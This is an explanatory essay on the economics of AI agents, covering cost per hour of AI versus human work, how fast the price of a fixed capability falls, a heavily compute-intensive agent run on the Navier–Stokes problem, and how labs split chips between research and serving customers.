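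Suppose a company spends E on an agent and gets work worth V. It should keep spending until the last dollar adds only one dollar of value. At that point E ÷ V equals the elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1, as it would be at Ord's saturation point if value grew in proportion to time horizon, the company gets an average of $10 of value for each dollar it spends. Agents could then do a large share of a company's valuable work while taking up a small share of its budget. METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the crossover directly, as an "expenditure horizon", the sum of money at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress.

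### Longer tasks and larger bills in late 2026

The 3% figure comes from models with time horizons of a few hours at most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The reanalysis used METR's older set of tasks, which gives unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours.

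AISI's rough guide to token use, described earlier, suggests that hourly cost may rise over that range. If a one-hour task takes a million tokens and a 40-hour week's work takes a billion, the week's work takes 25 times as many tokens per human hour. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, the one-hour task costs $2, under 2% of an engineer's pay for the same hours, and the week's work costs $2,000, or about 42%. A 27-hour task would take roughly 500 million tokens and cost about 30%.

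This is weak evidence against the ratio staying flat as tasks get longer. AISI's guide is accurate only to within a factor of about ten, and it mixes models of different ages and prices. Many of the tokens in a long run also come from the agent rereading its own record, and providers often discount those tokens. If the rise is real, a fleet could run only a twenty-fifth as many copies on week-long work as on hour-long work, which is a good part of the hundredfold drop in Ord's argument.

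Companies have reported large AI bills. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) reports that a coding agent uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens on a task as a simple chat prompt, that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, and that the research firm Gartner expects AI coding costs to exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that the cost of compute for the team is "far beyond the costs of the employees". The team does deep-learning research, so some of that compute may go on training models instead of running agents.

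These figures are not cost ratios, because they don't count the work the agents did. If agents cost 3% as much as an engineer for the same work, a token bill equal to the engineer's salary would buy about 33 hours of human work for each hour the engineer is paid, which would be a bargain. But Landymore reports that some heavy users run up more than $150,000 a month. At 3% of $120 an hour, that would buy about 42,000 hours of human work, the output of some 260 full-time engineers. It seems much more likely that a good deal of the spending is wasted, or that real projects cost more per hour of useful work than METR's tidy tasks do.

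Newsroom America's summary recommends dividing a company's total spending on AI-assisted development by the number of code changes that pass review and go into the product, while also tracking defects and rework. Comparing the result with the same figure for engineers working unaided would give a cost ratio that includes failures and human review, which would help settle whether frontier models cost more per hour of human work.

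### How long the first systems stay expensive

If an hour of AI work costs 3% as much as an hour of human work, selling it at the human rate pays for another 33 hours. At 30%, it pays for about three, so the loop that worried Ord could still start without outside money. In software, almost no measured ratio of AI to human cost is above 100%, excluding the prices of OpenAI's older models.

Models can cost more than people on other kinds of work. On the ARC-AGI puzzles described earlier, o3's record run cost about 900 times what a person would charge, and even GPT-5.2 cost a little over twice as much as a person. People charge little for these puzzles because they find them easy, whereas software engineers are expensive and developers have trained their models heavily on code. A system that could do every job would have to do many tasks that people do quickly and cheaply, and on those tasks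 it might initially cost much more than a person.

Someone who wants a new ability early can also pay for it by pushing a finished model far past its sweet spot. According to the reanalysis, the first demonstration of a human-level system will probably happen this way and cost more than human labour. Cheap human-level systems would then follow soon after, on this view, because the extra spending comes on top of a trend that does not depend on it.

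The trend gives a rough idea of how soon costly abilities become affordable. The made-up agent could handle 20-minute tasks at its sweet spot and 2-hour tasks for $100. If affordable time horizons double every three months, that sixfold gap would close in about 2.6 doublings, or eight months. Costly first systems would therefore give policymakers some warning, as Ord hoped, but only months of it at the present rate of progress.

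## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Ord's argument applies to the day a costly system is released. If the same result gets cheaper every year, customers will eventually be able to afford it, and the developer will be able to run many more copies of the system. A high launch price would then only delay the deployment overhang. The length of the delay depends on how far the launch price exceeds what customers will pay and how quickly the price falls.

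### Why the same result gets cheaper

The price of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token, and both can fall. Some of the savings per token come from software. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Other methods compress the working record a model keeps of its input, which frees memory for more users.

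Tokens also get cheaper when a smaller model can do the work of a larger one, since computation per token grows with the number of weights in use. One way to make such a model is to distill it from a frontier model's reasoning. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Newer models often need fewer tokens as well. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about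 fivefold a year.

Better chips contribute less than the other causes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these contributions in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

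To remove the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so hosts have little room for a markup. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4. They attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation.

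### Estimates of the yearly fall

In February, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. It had earlier found that the price per token needed to match particular scores fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. It now considers that work poor evidence for reasoning models, because a lower price per token does not help a user whose model writes far more tokens.

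*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate: the price of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The study found the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

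The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar difference on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

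The main evidence for a much slower fall is *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which matched 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price of a token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Almost all of the decline came from new models that launched at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. The constant-capability price did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

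Much of the gap between 40% a year and 13 times a year comes from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu describes prices across the whole market. Zhu's index also tracks the price of tokens, so a model that solves the same problem with a ninth of the tokens looks no cheaper. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price of completed tasks, but had to apply token counts measured once, in mid-2026, to every earlier month. A developer deciding how to run many copies would look for the cheapest adequate model, so Epoch AI's approach fits the overhang question better.

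Zhu's audit raises a problem for both approaches. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Excluding those six made the estimated fall in price much smaller under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models. If small models score higher than their ability warrants because they saw the questions in training, the price of a given ability falls more slowly than the price of a given score.

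### From a price gap to a delay

If the price falls by a constant factor f each year, after t years it is the launch price divided by fᵗ. Setting this equal to the price customers will pay, and solving for t, gives the delay:

**years until affordable = log(launch price ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall)**

Epoch AI imagines a first system that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, it will be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Customers who would pay $500 would therefore wait two years, or 2.9 years if the price falls only fivefold each year.

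| Basis | Yearly fall | Delay if 10 times too expensive | Delay if 100 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, list price per token | 1.7 times | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms alone | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, low estimate | 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, high estimate | 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| Roodman and Bye | 13 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

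The delays may be shorter for new capabilities, since their prices fall fastest. If the annual price decline slows smoothly from a factor of 75 to a factor of 4.7 over two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, a tenfold price gap closes in about seven months and a hundredfold gap in about sixteen.

The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a rough check of the formula. o3's record run in December 2024 cost about 900 times what a person would charge, so the formula predicts that matching a person's price would take 2.7 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 4.2 years if they fall 5-fold. By February 2026, fourteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% at $1.88 a puzzle, less than half a person's price. But most of o3's cost came from repeated attempts that added little, so a better model could save more on these puzzles than on a task where the extra tokens were useful.

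The price of long, open-ended work may not fall at the same rate. The benchmarks behind the fastest estimates consist mostly of questions with short answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the only software benchmark Gundlach and colleagues studied, they had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall in price. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents, however they are trained. A commenter on the article by Roodman and Bye expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checks and human sign-off.

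### Cheaper work and more copies

Customers benefit from a lower price whatever caused it, but a developer can run more copies on the same chips only if each task takes less computation. For example, a company that halves its prices to win customers does not gain any capacity.

The effective price firms paid for tokens fell 41% between March and early September 2026, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp reported by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The cost of renting AI chips rose over the year, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Cheaper chips therefore cannot explain the fall in token prices, which Phillips attributes to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The part of the fall that came from the price war freed no chips to run more copies.

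The factor of 3 a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms is therefore the better guide to how long a shortage of copies lasts. Suppose every task takes 100 times more compute, so the illustrative fleet can run 20,000 copies instead of 2 million. With no new chips, it could run about 60,000 copies after one year, 180,000 after two, and 2 million after 4.2. If the company also doubled its total chip capacity every year, the fleet could run 2 million copies again after about 2.6 years.

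The two barriers in Ord's argument can therefore fall at different times. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a system that launched at 100 times the affordable price becomes affordable in under two years. At that point, the fleet in this example could still run only about a quarter of the original number of copies, even with its chips doubling. Customers would want more copies than the company could supply, so the company would have good reason to buy more chips.

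Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year on benchmarks whose questions stayed the same. Each new level of ability may therefore launch at a higher price and take longer to become affordable. If the launch price is three times the previous one and prices then fall tenfold a year, the wait is about six months longer.

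### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

These estimates describe prices falling across the whole industry over time. A developer can also deliberately lower the price of one expensive ability through iterated distillation and amplification, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. As Ord explains, the program's network started out random, and the search called it thousands of times to pick promising moves and judge positions. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network on the moves the search had chosen and on who had won, and the improved network guided the next round.

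AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days, or about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games, with one round every 50 minutes. Within 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. With search, its final Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players.

Without search, the final network was rated 3,055. The version with search was rated 2,130 points higher, which corresponds to odds of more than 200,000 to 1 in its favour. Search still gave a large advantage after all those rounds of distillation. A company with a similar language model would have both a cheap system to run in large numbers and a much stronger, more expensive one for a few important problems.

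### Whether language models can do the same

Ord also notes that the engineering could take years and that the method could need too many rounds. If each round took a month, matching AlphaGo Zero's 1,160 rounds would take 97 years, so a language model would have to improve much more per round.

The rules of Go also decide who has won every game, so AlphaGo Zero always learned from a correct result. Mathematics and programming come closest to this, because a developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, test them automatically and train the model on those that pass. For essays, Ord suggests that a model could write, edit and grade many drafts, but the grades are only as good as the model's judgement. He thinks the method may produce superhuman ability in a few areas and fail elsewhere.

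An argument based on AlphaGo Zero holds that the main use of an expensive reasoning model is to produce training data for the next model. When the model reaches a right answer, the developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train a successor on the clean version. The search takes most of the computation, and the training takes comparatively little. The argument was a reply to people who took o3's high price as a sign that the overhang would shrink.

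Selling the model's expensive answers would take chips away from this work, and a few rounds later the company might have a better system that costs a tenth as much to run. Outsiders would see the company use a lot of electricity for some months and then release a cheap, capable model.

This reply assumes that the successor is cheap. A developer might instead use the expensive answers to train a larger model that costs more per token. Companies also have reasons to sell expensive systems. For example, OpenAI sold o1-pro, a costly version of o1, when it could have kept the compute for training.

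Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this picture. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the smaller o3-mini would beat o1 on many coding tasks at a much lower cost. Roodman and Bye report a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75%, and less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Cheap models do follow expensive ones, but the GPQA price fell about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average, and neither case shows how much of the gain came from training on a costlier model's answers.

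Tests without written reasoning show more directly whether abilities are moving into the weights. GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics without writing out its work, roughly double GPT-5.5's score. Epoch AI had already noted in February that models' single-pass abilities were improving exponentially, so a task that once needed a long chain of thought may later need only a few tokens.

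Iterated distillation would produce this result, but so would better pre-training, and OpenAI's pre-training improved quickly over the same months. Epoch AI thought that reinforcement learning was not driving the single-pass trend and that the trend might depend partly on larger models. If so, a higher cost per token offsets some of the saving from using fewer tokens. The evidence that cheap answers improved is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how they improved.

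### When the overhang comes back

For the removal argument, whether the price falls in public or in private matters more than exactly how fast it falls. In the public case, a company releases its costly system immediately. The illustrative fleet starts with 20,000 copies and grows over the next few years. The shock still arrives, but in stages, so people can study the system and change laws or jobs while it is scarce, which is the benefit Ord hoped for.

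In the private case, the company keeps the 20,000-copy system to itself and uses it to train a successor that needs a hundredth of the compute to run. On release day, the fleet can run 2 million copies of the successor. Outsiders would go from no access to very wide access in one step, although the company already had the ability. Only the company would have seen the high price delay the deployment overhang, which would have been hidden from everyone else.

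Regulation may not catch this. According to Ord, compute that a company uses to produce training data counts towards the training threshold in the EU's AI Act, but the resulting oversight applies only when the company places the model on the EU market. He suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. Without such disclosure, outsiders can infer little from a high price on the best public model about how cheaply a company can run its best private one.

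## The argument that concentrated compute creates a new overhang

A company with an expensive system can train a cheaper successor on its answers, but it can also pay the full price to run the original on one problem. Ord argues that if a task needs 100 times more compute, the same fleet can run only 1% as many copies. The counter-argument is that a company can use the same chips to spend 10,000 times the usual compute on a single problem, and the model may then do something nobody has seen it do.

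The run-time overhang is the gap between those results and the model's usual ones. The name was coined for convenience and is not an established term in the research literature.

### An ability that arrives without training

A model's results often keep improving at token budgets far above normal use, as AISI found in cybersecurity tests of up to 100 million tokens. A few companies own enough chips to use thousands of times more tokens than that on one task. If that much compute solves a problem, the company gains a new ability as soon as it decides to run the model at that scale, without another training run. Anyone who had tested the model at ordinary budgets would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

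Suppose a model has a 1-in-5,000 chance of solving some problem with 10 million tokens. An evaluator who tries 20 times has a 99.6% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who uses 130 billion tokens on the same model can make 13,000 attempts and, if the attempts are independent, has about a 93% chance of at least one success.

Evaluators can't easily match those budgets. OpenAI spent 130 billion output tokens on one mathematics problem in September 2026, at least 1,300 times as many as AISI's largest cybersecurity tests used. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, one such run would cost $6.5 million. Giving the same budget to each of AISI's 71 short cybersecurity tasks would cost about $460 million. Evaluators therefore have to test at smaller budgets and extrapolate, which works better for average benchmark scores than for one very hard problem.

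Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made much the same point before that run. On August 1, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Brown's comment that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, but "didn't spend a lot on each problem" and could push inference compute much further. Brown added that the model had not solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, but a newer OpenAI model solved one five weeks later.

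### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere in finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force drives it, and its total energy stays finite.

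OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, so they set the unfinished model to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

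One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in these equations after about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

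GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compared this with an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have taken a person 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work.

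### Tokens, dollars and chips

The agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, or about 410,000 a second. If all 10,000 worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, at 41 a second. A single chain of thought at that speed would have needed 100 years to reach the same total.

The real pace was probably uneven. If the Euler group started with the others, it finished about 38 hours before the end. If 10,000 agents had written all 130 billion tokens in those last 38 hours, each would have averaged 95 tokens a second.

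The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Most of the 50 million possible pairs of agents cannot have exchanged a private message, so most of the compute must have gone into work that agents did separately. Under Amdahl's law, a group that large can speed up only this kind of work.

Estimates of the cost differ by more than a factor of ten. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates several million. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million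 at Astra's public price. At the same price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

Damon Binder, who writes about the risks of new technology, estimates the computation directly in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). He calculates that the Navier–Stokes run used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $2.7 million, but warns that such estimates are highly uncertain because companies publish so little. The highest cost estimate, over $40 million, comes from the AINews newsletter and appears in AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next*. That would be more than $300 per million output tokens, six times Astra's price, so the lower estimates look more plausible.

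The total cost was $2.7 million to $6.5 million, or roughly $3 to $7 an hour for each agent. That is far less than a mathematician earns, and the total was large only because there were so many agents.

The run also needed only a modest share of a large company's chips. OpenAI could generate 130 billion tokens in ten minutes at the rate Epoch AI estimated for its GPT-5 output in 2025. The internal model probably needs more compute per token. Binder's figure implies 5 trillion FLOP per output token, which is 8 to 50 times Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5, perhaps partly because agents also read a lot. Even at 50 times, the run would have used the whole 2025 fleet for about eight hours, and OpenAI has had a year since then to add chips.

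### The part played by the budget

The run is an imperfect test of the argument because the model was still in training. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than Astra and upgraded it partway through. Giving the new model an ordinary budget for Navier–Stokes and giving Astra 130 billion tokens would separate the model's contribution from the budget's, but OpenAI has published neither experiment.

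The comparison with Euler suggests that scale mattered. Nearly 100 agents worked on Euler for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, against as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At the same writing speed, the Euler group would have produced about 740 million tokens, worth about $37,000 at Astra's price. An expert would expect Navier–Stokes to be harder, because viscosity tends to smooth out motion. Solving it took up to 176 times as much work. But the Navier–Stokes agents could also build on the Euler result, so the original 100 agents might have solved it too with a longer run.

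The other 170 billion tokens went to the remaining problems, including Euler. OpenAI announced no solution to the other Millennium problems it had tried. That is weak evidence that they could remain unsolved even with heavy use of compute, since OpenAI moved agents away from them as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising.

A company that wants to concentrate its compute also has to know which problem to use it on. OpenAI started with a rumour, set its agents to work on several problems and used the Euler success to choose among them. Willison points to a similar effect in computer security, where someone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can set agents to find it. Knowing that a solution exists makes it much less risky to spend millions of dollars looking for one.

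The agents also had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each of them a well-behaved solution. Quanta Magazine reports that their method fell short because adding the layers together made the outside force rough, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one. Spending on this scale may be more useful for completing a promising approach, in this case by making the force smooth, than for inventing one.

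The result also led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI replied that nobody there had seen the work, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

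Formal checking made the result credible within days. A model can write a 166-page proof that looks right but contains one fatal error that specialists might need months to find. Lean removes that problem, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. According to OpenAI, the Lean work came after the agents had found the proof, so they apparently had to judge one another's ideas by other means during the search. For a problem with no final check, such as choosing a business strategy, the owner of 10,000 agents might never learn which answer was right.

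### Results that took far less compute

Most of the mathematics that AI solved in 2026 needed far less than this budget. The table gives published figures except for three costs. The cost of the zeta result is its token count multiplied by Astra's price, and the Euler and Navier–Stokes costs are the estimates given above.

| Result (2026) | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit-distance conjecture, May | 32 hours | $1,000 |
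| Ten open problems, August | Not published | $2,000 for all ten |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | 31 million output tokens, about 60 subagents | $1,600 |
| Euler equations, September | Nearly 100 agents for 50 hours | $37,000 |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion output tokens, about 10,000 agents | $2.7 million to $6.5 million |
| 372 groups of results, October | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute each | $100 to $1,000 each |
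| Riemann hypothesis, November | Not published | Not published |

The unit-distance conjecture is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to the energy-research group EPRINC (2026), a model disproved it 80 years after Paul Erdős posed it, given a precise statement of the problem but no research directions.

None of the ten August problems had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost at roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model, or about $200 a problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read the figure as the cost of each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. The true cost per solution is therefore higher than $200 by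 an unknown amount.

Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, a model already on sale. Working from a generic prompt, without supervision or internet access, it solved five of them within 24 hours. Mowshowitz called this a "mathematical proofs overhang". A released model could do this work, and nobody had known because nobody had asked it to. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary tests miss abilities, but it exposed them through a better choice of questions and used little compute. Knowing that another model had found answers also helped.

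Anthropic's August result came from a more ambitious attempt. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the whole Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had already proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros. According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and raised the proven share to 67.2%.

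Claude did not prove the hypothesis, and the mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that there was no route from these methods to a proof. The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,000 times as many output tokens. Nobody has reported what the August version of Claude would have achieved with that many tokens.

On October 6 OpenAI released its largest batch of results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the papers form 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.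 OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Binder had enough data to estimate the compute cost of solving nine problems, which averaged about $110. The Navier–Stokes run used about 24,000 times as much compute as that average and 8,000 times as much as the most expensive of the nine. Formalising a proof in Lean often cost more than finding it, averaging $940 over 49 problems.

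The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be the best test of whether the hardest problems need concentrated spending, but Alpöge, who found the proof with internal Claude models, has not disclosed how much compute it took. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct the day after its release. The written draft is about 60,000 pages long.

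Outside guesses at the compute are based on the size of the proof. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) counts 17.4 million lines of Lean. The blogger, who had spent $1,300 on subscriptions to work on a smaller problem, guessed that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At 10 to 20 tokens a line, the finished code alone would be 170 to 350 million tokens, under 0.3% of the output of the Navier–Stokes run. Failed attempts and revisions must have used far more, but the finished proof doesn't show whether the total was closer to 1 billion tokens or 100 billion.

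*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's account, which credits Alpöge with choosing the setting for the argument and Claude with much of what followed. The work took about six weeks, on a timeline that begins with one of OpenAI's results from October 6 and ends on November 16. If that result mattered to the proof, a cheap search over thousands of problems helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

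Binder's ranking of open problems allows a rough test of whether extra effort on famous problems helps. Since May 2026, AI has solved or helped to solve five of the ten most-studied problems and 90 of the next 290, or 31%. Binder thinks the higher rate in the top ten may reflect luck or the extra effort companies put into famous problems. If every problem had the same 31% chance, at least five of the top ten would be solved about one time in six, so luck could plausibly explain the higher rate.

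### How far the reserve goes

Logarithmic returns limit what anyone can gain by concentrating compute. The illustrative fleet, at 100 million tokens a second, could write about 32 trillion tokens in 88 hours if it did nothing else. That is 240 times the Navier–Stokes run, or 2.4 more tenfold increases. The hypothetical model that gains 10 percentage points per tenfold increase would gain 24 points, and its owner would then have no compute left to add. If the fleet doubled every year, the extra chips would add only 3 points a year.

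This limit applies to average scores over many problems. With independent attempts, the chance of solving a single problem can rise from 5% to 95% with less than a hundredfold increase in compute. Someone interested only in that problem may see only failures over a very wide range of budgets, and then success. The logarithmic curve therefore limits how many new problems a large budget can solve, but is little help in predicting which ones.

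A company that concentrates compute on one problem also gives up many results on others. If each of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October release used the average of 1 to 20 million tokens, the whole set took 4 to 80 billion tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used more than that on one problem. Failed attempts may have used more tokens than successful ones, which would narrow the difference, but a company that wants as many results as possible should still spread its compute across many problems before concentrating any of it on one.

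Still, the number of problems is a severe limit only for someone who wants to put the whole fleet on one problem. The illustrative fleet could run about 240 groups the size of the Navier–Stokes run at once. A company that kept 99% of the fleet for customers could still run two at a time, and if each took 88 hours, it could finish about 200 a year.

Some problems also need to be solved only once. A proof, a flaw in widely used software or a better training algorithm can be shared at almost no cost once it is found, so a search that is far too expensive to repeat for every customer can be worthwhile if its result spreads. Work that must be done anew each time, such as answering a customer's letter, doesn't benefit from this, and Ord's count of copies is the better guide for such work.

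Another objection is that a better model will soon do the same work cheaply, so the run-time overhang would be short-lived. If the price of a fixed ability falls 13-fold a year, the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof would take almost four years to fall from $2.7 million to $110 through price trends alone. Better models can close the gap faster. The October release came a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, and its results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute each on average. But those results were for different problems, selected from thousands because they turned out to be solvable. Nobody has reported a cheap model proving the Navier–Stokes result without having seen the proof.

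How much a head start matters depends on the problem. A mathematician loses little by waiting a year for a proof, but in security the first person to find a flaw can use it before anyone else knows it exists. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and found some. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same search would cost under $8,000 a year later, but that helps a defender only if no attacker paid the higher price first.

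## Turning commercial inference chips to internal AI research

A company that gets a new AI capability first can use it for its own research, and could run the research agents on the chips that serve its customers. If it moved those chips quickly, the sudden impact of a new model would occur inside the company, possibly before outsiders had seen the model. The size of that impact depends on how many chips the company could spare and whether its research is limited by the number of agents or by something else.

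### How companies divide their compute

Leading developers already put half or more of their compute into research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. By 2025 the two shares were roughly equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Press reports collected by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

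These shares limit how much research compute a company can gain by switching chips from inference. If it stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would be multiplied by its total compute divided by its current research compute.

| Company and year | Research and training | Serving users | Research compute after a complete switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.4 times as much |
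| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | 2 times as much |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.7 times as much |

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents that investors saw that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. For 2025, *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts the company's inference bill at about $8.8 billion and assumes that inference took 40% of its compute. That share would lower the ceiling from 2 to 1.7.

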